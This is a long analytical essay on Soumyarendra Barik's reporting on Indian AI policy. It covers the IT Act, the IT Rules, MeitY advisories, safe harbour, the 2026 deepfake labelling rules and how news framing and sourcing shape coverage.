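# Recurring themes and framing in Soumyarendra Barik's AI policy journalism

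## Barik's reporting and the Indian rules it covers

Soumyarendra Barik is an Indian journalist who covers technology policy for The Indian Express, an English-language daily newspaper, and previously wrote for Entrackr, a news site about Indian startups. Barik reports on the government's dealings with technology companies and, in recent years, on artificial intelligence. Few people see the letters and draft rules that pass between a ministry and a company like Google. Most people learn about them from newspapers, so their understanding depends heavily on whom a reporter quotes and how much of the law the reporter explains.

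Only a few dates in Barik's career are firm. Barik had bylines at Entrackr on 2 April 2021, filed under news, and on 28 September 2021, filed under both news and policy. On 19 November 2025, the producers of *3 Things*, The Indian Express' daily news podcast, billed a guest as "The Indian Express' Soumyarendra Barik" in the description of the episode *When govt officials use AI, Madvi Hidma's killing, and Kishor on Bihar* (2025). Barik changed employers at some point between the second byline and the podcast episode.

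### Act, rule and advisory

Much of the news on this beat concerns documents of very different legal weight, which headlines tend not to distinguish. India governs AI largely through its law on online platforms, and a framework meant for AI itself is still some way off. On 8 October 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge, promised a consultation paper within a month, according to *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) in The New Indian Express, a separate newspaper from Barik's. Two months later the paper was late, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which writes most of the country's rules on platforms and AI, cited developments in advanced AI models, as Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported.

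Acts, which Parliament debates and passes, rank above the other kinds of rules. Only an Act can create a serious crime or grant an immunity. The relevant one is the Information Technology Act, 2000. Section 66D, for instance, punishes cheating by impersonation through a computer with up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees. The offence does not depend on the tool, so it can cover a fraudster who uses a cloned voice as well as one who uses a stolen photograph.

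An Act usually lets the government fill in details through rules, which a ministry "notifies" by publishing them in the official gazette. Rules are binding, but a court can strike them down if they go beyond the Act. The relevant rules here are the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, or IT Rules. They place duties on "intermediaries", which the law firm Freshfields describes as anyone who receives, stores or sends electronic records on another person's behalf. That includes social networks, search engines, telecom operators and payment sites. Since 20 February 2026 the IT Rules have also covered synthetically generated information, their term for AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that appear real.

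An advisory, the least formal of these instruments, is only a letter in which a ministry tells companies what it expects. It requires neither a vote in Parliament nor the procedure for making a rule, and the ministry can withdraw a demand just as easily. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* recounts that in March 2024 MeitY replaced one advisory with another, dropping a demand that companies get permission before releasing certain AI systems. The ministry still issues advisories. In early December 2026, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported a new one asking platforms to show users the government notices that led to the removal of their posts.

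### How safe harbour gives a letter force

A large company would obey a letter that is not law mostly to keep its safe harbour under section 79 of the Act, which protects a platform from liability for what its users post. Without this protection, a social network could be liable for an enormous number of posts it had no part in writing. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* stresses that the protection is conditional. A platform keeps it only by observing "due diligence", and the IT Rules set out what that involves.

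*Potential dangers posed by AI tools* (2023), MeitY's answer to a question in the upper house of Parliament, describes the rules on takedowns and platform liability. In a hypothetical case, someone posts a fake video in which a well-known cardiologist appears to sell a cure for diabetes, and the cardiologist complains to the platform. Under the rules as they stood in December 2023, the platform would have 24 hours to take the video down. If it missed that deadline, rule 7 of the IT Rules would remove its immunity under section 79, and it could face punishment under any applicable law, including the penal code.

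In addition to these ordinary legal requirements, MeitY had sent the big platforms advisories about deepfakes, which asked, among other things, for removal "well within the timeframes" that the rules laid down. A platform that deleted the cardiologist's video after 23 hours would comply with the rule without doing what the advisory asked.

Under the wording of rule 7, a platform should face no penalty for ignoring the letter, because the rule penalises a failure to observe the rules and the letter is not one of them. The ministry's warning was limited in the same way, since platforms would lose safe harbour if they failed in the diligence "as provided in the IT Rules". But the warning was the last item in the same list as the requests, so a company's lawyer reads both together and has to guess whether a judge would one day treat the letter as a guide to what diligence means. Even if the lawyer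 puts the chance of an adverse ruling at one in fifty, obeying is still cheaper whenever the loss would be more than fifty times the cost of deleting faster.

According to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour*, no rule made safe harbour depend on obeying advisories, and platforms could contest them or delay acting on them "without consequence". That is right about the text of the rules but probably underestimates how readily companies comply. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva is closer in saying that platforms that complied did so to manage risk, although no provision required it. That risk has grown as deadlines have shortened. In February 2026 the government cut the time for removing "unlawful" content from 36 hours to 3, according to Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026), which leaves platforms very little room to do better than the rule requires.

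The government has since moved to end the doubt by publishing a draft amendment on 30 March 2026. Its rule 3(4) would oblige intermediaries to follow MeitY's written advisories, directions, guidelines and similar documents as part of due diligence. Ignoring the letter would then by itself put safe harbour at risk. Human Rights Watch objects that platforms would have to comply with executive instructions where the law had called for a court order or a government notification. But each direction would have to state its legal basis and scope, and stay consistent with the Act and existing rules, King Stubb & Kasiva note. In August the rule was still a proposal, and an official said the ministry might notify it separately from the rest of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

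It is also unclear whether an AI company's chatbot counts as an intermediary, because it composes its own words rather than carrying other people's as a social network does. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reported that the government, asked about this in July 2026, told Parliament that the answer depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs. A company outside the definition has no safe harbour to lose, so a threat to remove it would mean little, but the company might have to answer directly for what its system produces.

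### What framing means, and how to see it

A reporter covering one of these letters could present it as a government protecting people from fraud, or as officials giving orders they have no legal authority to give. Framing is the choice of which facts, causes and voices to put forward, and it shapes what kind of problem the reader sees. Every report involves this choice, which need not reflect any error or bias.

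ThePrint carried two reports on the March 2026 draft with accurate headlines that gave different impressions of it. One headline, which began "Comply or lose safe harbour" and went on to binding orders, made the draft sound like a threat. The other, *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms' compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026), from the news agency PTI, made it sound like a minor administrative change. But PTI's opening sentence also included a warning from the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, that the change would tie safe harbour to obedience. The headline left that out, which is a reason not to judge an article's framing by its headline.

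Four features of a news report make framing visible enough for two readers to compare notes.

It matters who speaks in Barik's stories and whether they are named. The August story about the draft rule relied on "a government official". An unnamed official can test an idea in public and drop it later without consequence, while a named minister can be held to the quotation. It also matters whether anyone outside government gets to respond.

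The legal authority a report cites for a demand also matters, because "the government has ordered" and "the ministry has advised" may describe the same letter. Readers can tell how much legal force the letter has only if the report refers to the Act, a rule or an advisory. Hindustan Times' December story was careful about this, noting that the new advisory leaves out blocking orders under section 69A, a separate power in the Act.

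Reports on Indian policy often compare it with foreign law, and the choice of comparison affects how readers judge the policy. An Indian advisory may look thin beside a detailed European statute but can look heavy-handed beside the approach of a country that leaves the matter to companies.

The last element is the harm that the report names. The coverage of Vaishnaw's consultation paper shows how much this can change within one story. In October, The New Indian Express reported that the minister called deepfakes a "nuisance" that could do great damage to society. By December, Hindustan Times was putting the delay in the context of global concerns about AI and encryption. Both reports covered the same consultation paper, but a reader of the first would expect rules about fake videos, while a reader of the second might expect rules about what the most capable systems can do.

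### The record of Barik's AI coverage

A search by subject and by the podcast's wording found three dated items that name Barik. The two from Entrackr are about facial recognition, a form of AI already in wide use before chatbots dominated the news.

| Date | Outlet | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2021 | Entrackr | An Uber driver's complaint about facial recognition |
| 28 September 2021 | Entrackr | A government plan for facial recognition of masked faces |
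| 19 November 2025 | The Indian Express, *3 Things* podcast | Government officials' use of AI |

None of Barik's articles were read in full. The Entrackr entries are based on headlines and the podcast entry on a written description, and the list is incomplete. It omits an Indian Express report that Barik may well have written. Vision IAS's *Red flags in Govt* (2025) summarised that report for students of current affairs on 7 November 2025, twelve days before the podcast episode on the same subject, but the summary has no byline and the shared subject does not prove that Barik wrote the report.

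Three items are enough to show that Barik covered a subject, but too few to show a habit. If a reporter cited European law in three out of every ten AI stories, which would be a marked tendency, three stories drawn at random would still include no such citation about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). These three are also not a random sample, because they are whatever a search engine happened to find. None dates from between September 2021 and November 2025, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT and the March 2024 advisory, and nothing in the table is recent enough to cover the labelling rules of 2026.

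Headlines are also weak evidence because editors write them at most news organisations. A podcast has a similar problem because the host picks the questions. Barik's part of the November episode ran for less than fifteen minutes, with the next guest starting at 14:49.

A topic's absence from the table is even harder to interpret, because newsrooms divide subjects among journalists. The table includes nothing on the dangers of highly capable AI systems, for example. In May 2024, according to its episode list, The Indian Express' podcast *3 Things* had another of the paper's journalists, Bijin Jose, explain artificial general intelligence and why many people in the technology industry fear it. That same week, it had Anand Trivedi, a director at the security company CyberProof, discuss election deepfakes. If Barik never wrote about either subject, the whole explanation could be how editors assigned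 stories, rather than a lack of interest.

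## Government advisories, their legal authority and the sources quoted

Between December 2023 and March 2024, MeitY sent online platforms three advisories touching on AI, one of which it replaced after two weeks. The advisories' legal status was unclear, so every reporter who covered them had to choose how to describe them. The fullest account in The Indian Express, the newspaper Barik writes for, is *Centre scraps requirement to seek its nod before launching ‘untested’ AI*. It circulates without a byline, so it is evidence of how the paper handled the story, but Barik may or may not have written it.

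### From deepfakes to a demand for permission

The ministry sent the first letter on 26 December 2023, after a run of deepfakes of actors and businesspeople. NDTV (2023) reported that the ministry had "advised" platforms such as Instagram and X to tell users in precise language what they may not post. In a February 2024 reply in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, the government used a stronger verb for the same letter, saying MeitY had "directed" intermediaries to comply with their due diligence duties. The ministry also wanted platforms to align their terms of use with rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules, which lists prohibited content, and to warn users about that content at log-in.

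A dispute over Google's chatbot Gemini then widened the subject from what users post to what AI systems generate. A journalist had asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist", and the answer angered the government. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for IT, called Gemini's responses "direct violations" of rule 3(1)(b), according to Outlook India. The same article cited an Indian Express report in which an unnamed senior official said the answers about Modi were the "trigger" for a notice to Google.

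On 1 March 2024, with a general election weeks away, MeitY told platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to users in India. It suggested a consent pop-up warning users that answers might be wrong, as IAPP noted. It also told platforms to ensure their systems did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of the election, and to embed metadata in AI-generated content so others could trace it, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech.

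Startups objected at once. ThePrint's *Govt clarifies on advisory asking companies to seek nod for AI platforms* reported that Chandrasekhar said on 4 March that the permission requirement was for "significant" platforms and would not apply to startups. He announced this exemption in a public message, but the text of the advisory did not change. Eleven days later the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement for everyone. Companies could release an unreliable model if they labelled its output as possibly wrong. They also had to label AI-generated content, Outlook Business' *Govt Removes Permit Requirement For Untested AI Models; Calls For Labelling Content* reported.

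### The argument over legal force

The government defended the letters in two ways that are difficult to reconcile. After the outcry in March, it said it had issued only an advisory, not a regulatory framework, as The Wire, an independent news site, reported. But the ministry also said it had issued the 15 March version under the IT Act and the IT Rules, which are binding law, according to the magazine Swarajya.

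Both statements can be true if a letter has no force of its own and only reminds companies of rules that do. This explanation fits the December advisory fairly well, because a platform that ignored it would mostly have been neglecting duties the IT Rules already imposed. It doesn't fit the permission requirement, which came only from the letter of 1 March. No existing rule obliged a company to ask the ministry before launching software.

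The Wire reported that Apar Gupta, a lawyer and co-founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, asked Chandrasekhar on 4 March under which legal power or statute the ministry had issued the advisory. The Quint, another news site, argued that the letter might be *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Parliament has granted. The Internet Governance Project added that, because the status of AI models under the IT Rules was unclear, a company could have argued in court that the due diligence duties did not cover its model.

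Critics also complained that the ministry had not defined its main terms. The Quint listed "bias", "unreliable" and "under-testing" among them. A developer who knew that a chatbot got one answer in twenty wrong could not tell from the letter whether that made it unreliable, or how much more testing would make it acceptable. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the whole effort a "rushed foray" into regulation.

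Chandrasekhar replied that asking permission, labelling output and getting users' consent were an "insurance policy" for platforms, which consumers could otherwise sue. This is a reasonable argument for labels and consent, since a company that has warned its users is in a better position when one of them complains. It's a poor argument for permission, because the ministry had no power to grant immunity and its approval would have done little to protect a company from lawsuits.

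Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, credited the government with agility for the withdrawal. The ministry did move fast, and a bad rule might have stayed in force for much longer. But the replacement left open whether the ministry had the legal power to make its requests. The ministry again presented them as due diligence under the IT Rules, which didn't require anyone to label a chatbot as fallible. The Indian Express made the same point in its report on the withdrawal, calling this the remaining "area of concern" about government overreach.

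### Whom The Indian Express quoted

That report opens with the government's retreat "after facing intense backlash". It first quotes the new advisory, without identifying the source from which the paper "has learnt" of it. It then describes the earlier letter's demand for permission and the government's assurance to startups, naming no official for either. Next, it quotes two critics by name. Aravind Srinivas, founder of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", and Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, called it a "travesty". The last source is a Google blog post about limits on the election questions that Gemini would answer.

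The only named sources are a founder and an investor, both based in the United States. The paper quotes no official by name. It also quotes no lawyer, election specialist or digital rights group, although Gupta had publicly raised the central legal question eleven days before the replacement.

The paper itself raised the question of legal authority, but only in its closing paragraph. That paragraph notes that advisories are not legally binding and that India's technology laws do not directly cover large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It says "questions were raised" about the legal basis, without naming anyone who raised them. A reader who stopped halfway would have taken the story to be about whether regulation hurts innovation, and would not have learned that the ministry might have lacked the power to regulate in this way.

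The report has weaker support for treating Google's limits on election questions as an effect of the advisory. Google announced them days after the letter, but it had already said in December 2023 that it would restrict its chatbot's election answers ahead of the US vote, so it might have done the same in India without the letter. The ministry's pressure may still have affected the timing.

Some of these choices followed from the event itself. Any reporter covering the story in March 2024 had to deal with the permission requirement and the industry's anger about it, as other coverage shows. Aroon Deep covered the same advisory for The Hindu, another national daily, six days before the ministry replaced it. *Why has the government issued an AI advisory?* (Deep, 2024) opens with three questions: what the advisory signals to technology companies, whether they will need permission, and why some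 in the industry think it will hinder innovation. All three concern companies, as do most of the quotations in The Indian Express. The emphasis on business is therefore weak evidence of either newspaper's preferences.

Reporters had more freedom in their choice of words. Outlook Business described the replacement as having "fine-tuned" the compliance requirement, while The Indian Express wrote that the government had "gone back on its position". Both descriptions fit the documents, but the first suggests a ministry adjusting details and the second suggests one that had lost an argument. The Indian Express also went further than reporting the event required by describing a "tussle" over whether generative AI platforms should have safe harbour, and by suggesting that the government's objection to some chatbot answers might extend to lawful ones.

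### When the labels became law

Labelling of AI content moved from a letter to a binding rule in under two years. In October 2025, MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules, which Outlook Money described as giving labelling a clear legal basis. Under the draft, a label would have had to cover at least 10% of an image or the first 10% of an audio clip, according to Vision IAS's *As India looks to mandate AI content labelling* (2025), a summary of an Indian Express article. An hour-long recording would have needed a six-minute label.

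The final rules, which the ministry notified on 10 February 2026, dropped the percentage and required "prominent" labels instead, as Freshfields noted. They also narrowed the definition of synthetically generated information. The definition excludes photographs that a phone's camera app retouches automatically, and film-makers need not label special effects, according to an unsigned newspaper explainer, LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?*. Platforms with more than five million users must ask uploaders to declare AI-made content and check the declaration by technical means before publishing. The rules ban some synthetic content, including forged documents and deepfakes that falsely represent a real person.

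The legal footing was much firmer than in 2024. The government issued the amendments under section 87 of the IT Act, its power to make rules, as SabrangIndia's *Synthetic Content, Three-Hour Compliance and the Risk of Over-Removal* explained. The same amendments shortened almost every deadline that platforms face. These are the changes that the LexisNexis explainer and Business Standard reported:

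| What sets off the deadline | Before | From 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A government or court order | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Intimate images shared without consent | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Users' reports of other "sensitive" content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other user complaints, such as defamation | 2 weeks | 1 week |

Sources describe the three-hour deadline differently. *Govt sets 3-Hour deadline for social media platforms* (2026), from the official broadcaster News On AIR, presented it as a deadline for "AI-generated or deepfake content". The explainer was more accurate, noting that the shorter limits apply to all content. The German broadcaster DW reported that authorities can order the removal of anything they consider illegal under any Indian law, including laws on public order and national security. Someone who read only the official version would not learn that the deadline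 also covers an ordinary post criticising the police, if an authority deems the post unlawful.

The government said it made the change because harmful content had spread too far before the old deadlines ran out. That is a real problem, especially for someone whose intimate images are circulating. But Newsreel Asia objected that a three-hour deadline turns a careful legal judgement into an emergency response. A platform that risks losing safe harbour will tend to delete posts whenever its staff are unsure, including lawful ones.

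Once the measure had clear legal force, reporters moved from asking whether the ministry could make the demand to asking how companies would meet it. According to Vision IAS's summary, the October 2025 Indian Express article set out the labelling duties and examined what Meta and Google already did. The LexisNexis explainer covered definitions, detection tools and deadlines. The shift is partly sensible, because section 87 resolves the question Gupta asked in 2024. But section 87 doesn't settle whether these particular rules stay within the Act, which matters more now because companies can't ignore a rule as they might an advisory. Only signed articles by Barik on both the advisory and the rules could show whether his own questions shifted in the same way.

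### Does the news follow the officials?

In 1990, the American political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed the "indexing" hypothesis, which holds that reporters tend to match the range of views in their stories to the range of views among officials. In his account, they do this because they need sources who are authoritative and easy to reach, and officials are both. Outside critics also get space when officials disagree in public, because the subject then seems open to debate, but they tend to drop out of the news when officials agree, however many people share their opinion.

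Bennett's main case was The New York Times' coverage of US funding for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s. Opposition to the funding was prominent in the paper while Congress resisted the funding, and became less prominent when Congress gave in, although polls showed most Americans were still against it.

The Indian Express' report on the 2024 reversal is weak evidence against indexing, even though its only named critics are outside government, because it appeared after the ministry had backed down. By then the critics' view was close to the official one, and quoting them helped to explain the change. The fortnight before the reversal, while the permission requirement still stood, is a better test. If indexing held strictly, mainstream newspapers should have carried little criticism in those two weeks. Deep's article of 9 March counts against that, because it took up the industry's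 objections while the ministry was still defending the requirement. The article is not conclusive, though, because Chandrasekhar had narrowed the advisory on 4 March, so officials had already signalled that its scope was open to argument.

The coverage of the 2026 rules fits the hypothesis better. The LexisNexis explainer drew on a ministry document, an unnamed senior official and a law firm's analysis of the new duties, and it quoted no opponents of the rules. The objections appeared in two smaller outlets, SabrangIndia and Newsreel Asia. None of this coverage mentions official dissent over the rules, and indexing would predict this division between mainstream and smaller outlets.

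There is a simpler explanation for at least some of the difference. Srinivas and Casado had attacked the advisory in public, so a reporter on a deadline could quote them without calling them. Large platforms that depend on the ministry's goodwill may prefer to object in private. A few reports aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from Bennett's. Doing so would require counting every critic quoted in one newspaper, week by week, and comparing the counts with what officials were saying at the time.

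### What access brings and what it leaves out

Reporters on this beat depend on officials. The public may hear of an advisory only if a recipient or an official shares it. The Indian Express could quote the 15 March letter because someone had disclosed its contents to the paper. In its February 2024 report on Gemini, the paper also reported that a notice to Google was coming, which gave readers a chance to object early.

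Relying on officials can mislead readers when nobody checks what they say. In the LexisNexis explainer, the unnamed official argued that large platforms have sophisticated tools for detecting synthetic content and that the rules merely require detection they already perform. The Indian Express' October article, as summarized by Vision IAS, gives reason to doubt this. It reported that Meta and Google did label AI content but enforced their policies inconsistently, and that much AI content on Instagram had no label. A platform can have a detection tool that doesn't work on most uploads, and a reporter can check for this by looking at the platform.

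Officials are least useful as sources when the story is about them. This was true of Barik's November 2025 appearance on 3 Things, about concerns that government officials were using AI to gather information for policies and write speeches. A ministry spokesperson could explain what the rules allow, but has an interest in playing down any breach. A reporter would need internal documents, or staff willing to describe what they type into a chatbot.

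## Comparisons with the EU and US, and the AI risks covered

India has no general law on AI. The closest equivalent is MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a set of principles and an action plan that companies can ignore without penalty. In the foreword, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, wrote about algorithmic bias and protecting vulnerable groups. The plan gives roles to an AI Governance Group and to the AI Safety Institute that India announced in January 2025. India has created neither an AI regulator nor any powers specific to AI, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The binding rules are mainly the IT Rules on synthetic content, a data protection law that takes effect in phases until 2027, and the requirements of some financial and medical regulators.

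The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a law specifically for AI. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) lists as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act sets different duties for developers and for the businesses that use their systems. Since August 2025, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have also had to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act applies in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, so a newspaper that compares India with "EU rules" has to check which rules already apply.

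The US has relied mostly on voluntary commitments by companies and on executive orders. In 2024, Mohanty and Sahu described this approach as self-regulation and judged that the orders had a limited effect on the developers of advanced models. President Trump revoked the main order in January 2025, and California passed its own law on the most capable models that September.

How India compares with the EU and US depends on the subject. Its guidelines for AI developers are closer to the American approach than to the European one. But India has binding labelling rules for deepfakes, and the EU's AI Act also requires their disclosure. A reporter who wrote that India regulates AI more lightly than Europe would therefore be right about developers but could mislead readers about deepfakes.

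### Foreign countries in the coverage

Barik's two Entrackr headlines and the description of the podcast episode don't mention European or American law, so they offer no comparison to check for accuracy. The earliest story, Barik's report on the Uber driver, could not have drawn a comparison with the AI Act because it appeared on 2 April 2021, nineteen days before the European Commission proposed the Act. But European data protection law had already given people a right, since 2018 and with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machines. A reporter could have asked whether an Indian driver had a similar right.

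When the masked-face story ran in September 2021, the European Commission's draft was already public and included limits on police use of live facial recognition in public places. But a comparison at that point would have been between an Indian plan and a European proposal that was three years from becoming law.

The Indian Express report of November 2025 on officials' use of AI may be the one behind Barik's podcast appearance. Vision IAS's summary of it describes the US and China as rivals and as the homes of technology companies, but not as models for regulation. The summary mentions trade tensions with Washington, India's ban on TikTok after border clashes with China, and the earlier promotion of Koo, an Indian social network, as a replacement for Twitter. These comparisons present dependence on foreign companies as the problem, whereas a comparison with the AI Act would have drawn attention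 to the duties those companies owe their users.

Other governments' restrictions on chatbots were a closer match. India's finance ministry told its departments on 29 January 2025 to avoid AI tools on office devices, and Outlook Business' *FinMin Directs Officers Not to Use ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Other AI Models* compared this with steps by Australia and Italy to protect official systems from DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. The comparison is inexact because the other two governments were responding to one Chinese product, while the Indian note also named the American ChatGPT and covered AI tools in general. India's concern was therefore broader than distrust of China.

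### Sorting the reports by risk

AI coverage can be sorted into four categories by the main risk it covers: deepfakes and misinformation; privacy, work and unfair treatment; government secrecy and security; and severe risk from highly capable systems. Both Entrackr stories belong in the second category. The Uber headline is about a driver who blamed faulty facial recognition for lost work, a claim the company denied. The other story is about a government plan for a tool to recognise people wearing masks, and its headline mentions the privacy concerns the plan had raised.

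The Uber complaint illustrates how a small technical error can become a serious harm. A face check compares a new photograph with one on file and rejects the person if the two differ by more than a set amount. If the system wrongly rejects an honest driver once in every thousand checks, a driver who takes one check a day for 300 working days has about a 26% chance of at least one wrongful rejection (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.26). The driver loses a fare or two if a person reviews the case within minutes, but may lose the job if nobody does. The company could loosen the match to reduce these errors, but it would then let through more impostors.

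Masks pose a different danger because a tool that has to work from the eyes and forehead has less information, so it is more likely to confuse two people. A person in a crowd also may not know that a camera has checked them. Mohanty and Sahu distinguish harm, which has already happened, from risk, which combines the chance of a future harm with its severity. By that distinction, the driver alleged a harm, while critics of the masked-face plan were pointing to a risk. Both concerns differ greatly from the AI safety framing because neither depends on the system being especially capable, and the driver complained that the system did not work well enough.

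In May 2023, Kul Bhushan reported for Entrackr on a government tool that used facial recognition to weed out more than 3.6 million fraudulent phone numbers. The headline presents the technology as a remedy for fraud, whereas both of Barik's headlines mention someone's objection to it. This may reflect a difference in framing, but the stories covered different events, and a headline writer has less reason to mention a complaint when officials are announcing a success.

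### A debatable case

The November 2025 podcast episode is harder to classify because The Indian Express's description did not specify the concerns about officials' use of AI. One might be that a chatbot invents a statistic and an official puts it in a policy paper, which would fall under misinformation. Another might be that officials reveal confidential plans to a foreign company.

The newspaper report published twelve days earlier supports the second reading, if it is the report behind the episode. According to Vision IAS's summary, it focused mainly on "inference", the possibility that an AI company could work out what officials intend from the questions they ask. For example, an official in the commerce ministry might ask a chatbot for recent figures on steel imports, a colleague might ask how other countries have defended steel tariffs in trade disputes, and a third might ask for help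 with a speech about domestic steelmakers. None of them would have disclosed a secret, but anyone who could see all the prompts might guess that India was about to raise tariffs.

Sify, a technology site that discussed an Indian Express article on the same danger, also described a simpler one, in which an employee uploads a sensitive document and its contents end up on a foreign server. A ministry can deal with that by forbidding uploads. Inference is harder to prevent because each question looks harmless on its own. Banning chatbots on office devices would help only if officials did not ask the same questions on their own phones. They may well do so, since the newspaper reported that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity were offering Indians free access to paid services through telecom partnerships.

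This report therefore classes the episode under government secrecy and security, though it could arguably go under privacy. The newspaper also asked in its headline whether AI models could "leverage citizens' data", and a reader worried about their own chats might reasonably treat that as the main point. Only three items of Barik's AI coverage are known, and moving this one to privacy would put all three in that category.

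The remedies in the report count against placing its concern in the category of severe risk, though someone could argue for that category because a more capable model would be better at inferring a government's plans. The report described at least 12 Indian language models in development, under a government programme worth about 10,370 crore rupees (103.7 billion), and officials' encouragement of domestic software. An Indian-run model would keep the prompts out of foreign hands even if it were as capable as ChatGPT. Changing the owner's nationality would do little to address a fear that people might lose control of a powerful system.

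### Is the missing subject the reporter's choice?

None of the three items uses an AI safety framing. This may be because Barik prefers to write about present harms, or because Indian policy was about deepfakes, so a reporter who followed the government would have had little occasion to write about more severe risks.

A good deal of evidence supports the second explanation. The March 2024 advisory and the labelling rules dealt mostly with what AI systems tell or show people, and the word "safety" often had this meaning in Indian policy too. IndiaAI, the government body that runs the national AI programme, listed the themes of a call for research projects in *India Takes the Lead*, an article about the new AI Safety Institute. They included watermarking, ethical frameworks, deepfake detection tools, risk assessment and stress testing. The last two could apply to dangerous capabilities, but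 most of the list concerns kinds of harm that were already in the news, so a reporter could cover the institute thoroughly without mentioning loss of control.

For the same reason, counting how often an article uses the word "safety" would be a poor way to measure its framing. Counting the phrase "loss of control" is not much more reliable. Mohanty and Sahu include it in a table of 13 AI risks, but their example is a newspaper report about an algorithm used by Spanish police that rated a woman as safe before her husband killed her. The case was a failure of human oversight, but it involved a risk-scoring tool rather than a system that people cannot correct or shut down.

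The Indian debate did include severe risks. The same table lists the misuse of AI in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and superintelligence whose goals diverge from human interests. Mohanty and Sahu thought that superintelligence needed no additional regulation, and that deepfakes needed clarifications or targeted amendments to existing law. So by November 2024 a journalist in Delhi could have found people who had considered severe risks, though they might not have thought them urgent.

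Officials also disagreed about how far to regulate AI. MeitY favoured a light touch, but another official involved in AI policy told Mohanty and Sahu that it was "not doing enough" about the risks. A member of the prime minister's economic advisory council had published a report calling for "proactive regulatory intervention". A reporter who spoke mainly to MeitY would have heard a more relaxed view of AI than one who spoke to other parts of the government. Some of the apparent influence of the government's policy agenda may therefore come from the reporter's choice of sources.

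Official statements also addressed severe AI risk in February 2026. That month, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of international meetings that began in Britain in 2023. Vaishnaw wrote a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science of AI risk, in which he endorsed "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" commitments. Under such a commitment, a company might promise that if tests show its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has added specified protections. Vaishnaw also tied safety in India and other developing countries to inclusion and access to computing power, so a reporter could have used the foreword to frame AI safety around either severe risk or inclusion and access.

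In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, a podcast from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh and Ravindran (2026) set out to rebut the common view that India had "left frontier risks behind". Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist, co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, so he has first-hand knowledge of the discussions but also a reason to defend them.

Barik's own subjects fit neither explanation well. Deepfakes do not appear in the coverage, as they should if the deepfake agenda had determined it. The two Entrackr stories predate that agenda by about two years. The podcast episode does seem to have followed an official concern, but that concern was about what foreign AI companies could infer from officials' prompts. The coverage shows that a technology reporter in India had more than deepfakes to write about, but the evidence is too thin to establish that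 Barik chose to leave severe risk out, especially since editors may have given the subject to someone else.

### The agenda in late 2026

Official language changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. Vaishnaw called safety "the most important point" when he promised the consultation paper on 8 October, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He still seemed to have familiar harms in mind, talking about people believing deepfakes and about workers' skills, and he wanted industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with risks. Fifteen days later he went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that the government had said only months before that India did not need a cross-sector law at that stage.

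By December, MeitY was blaming the paper's delay on developments in advanced AI models, Hindustan Times reported. The ministry had missed its own deadline and had an obvious motive to blame something outside its control, but its explanation makes sense only if it now expects the paper to cover those models, or at least wants the public to think so. India already had binding rules on deepfakes, and the ministry would have had little reason to delay a paper that dealt only with deepfakes because of news about the most capable models.

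It is unknown whether Barik's coverage moved in the same direction, because the latest of the three items dates from almost eleven months before Vaishnaw's October announcement. Searches found no reporting by Barik on the summit, the AI Safety Institute or frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos, but they also returned no pages from The Indian Express' website, where it would normally appear.

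Coverage of the delay would be a good test of whether Barik has a personal approach, because every technology reporter in Delhi had the same ministry explanation to work with. If Barik and reporters at rival newspapers all led with advanced models, the event would most likely explain that choice. Evidence of a personal approach would be stronger if only Barik led with deepfakes, or if only Barik asked which models had worried the ministry and why.
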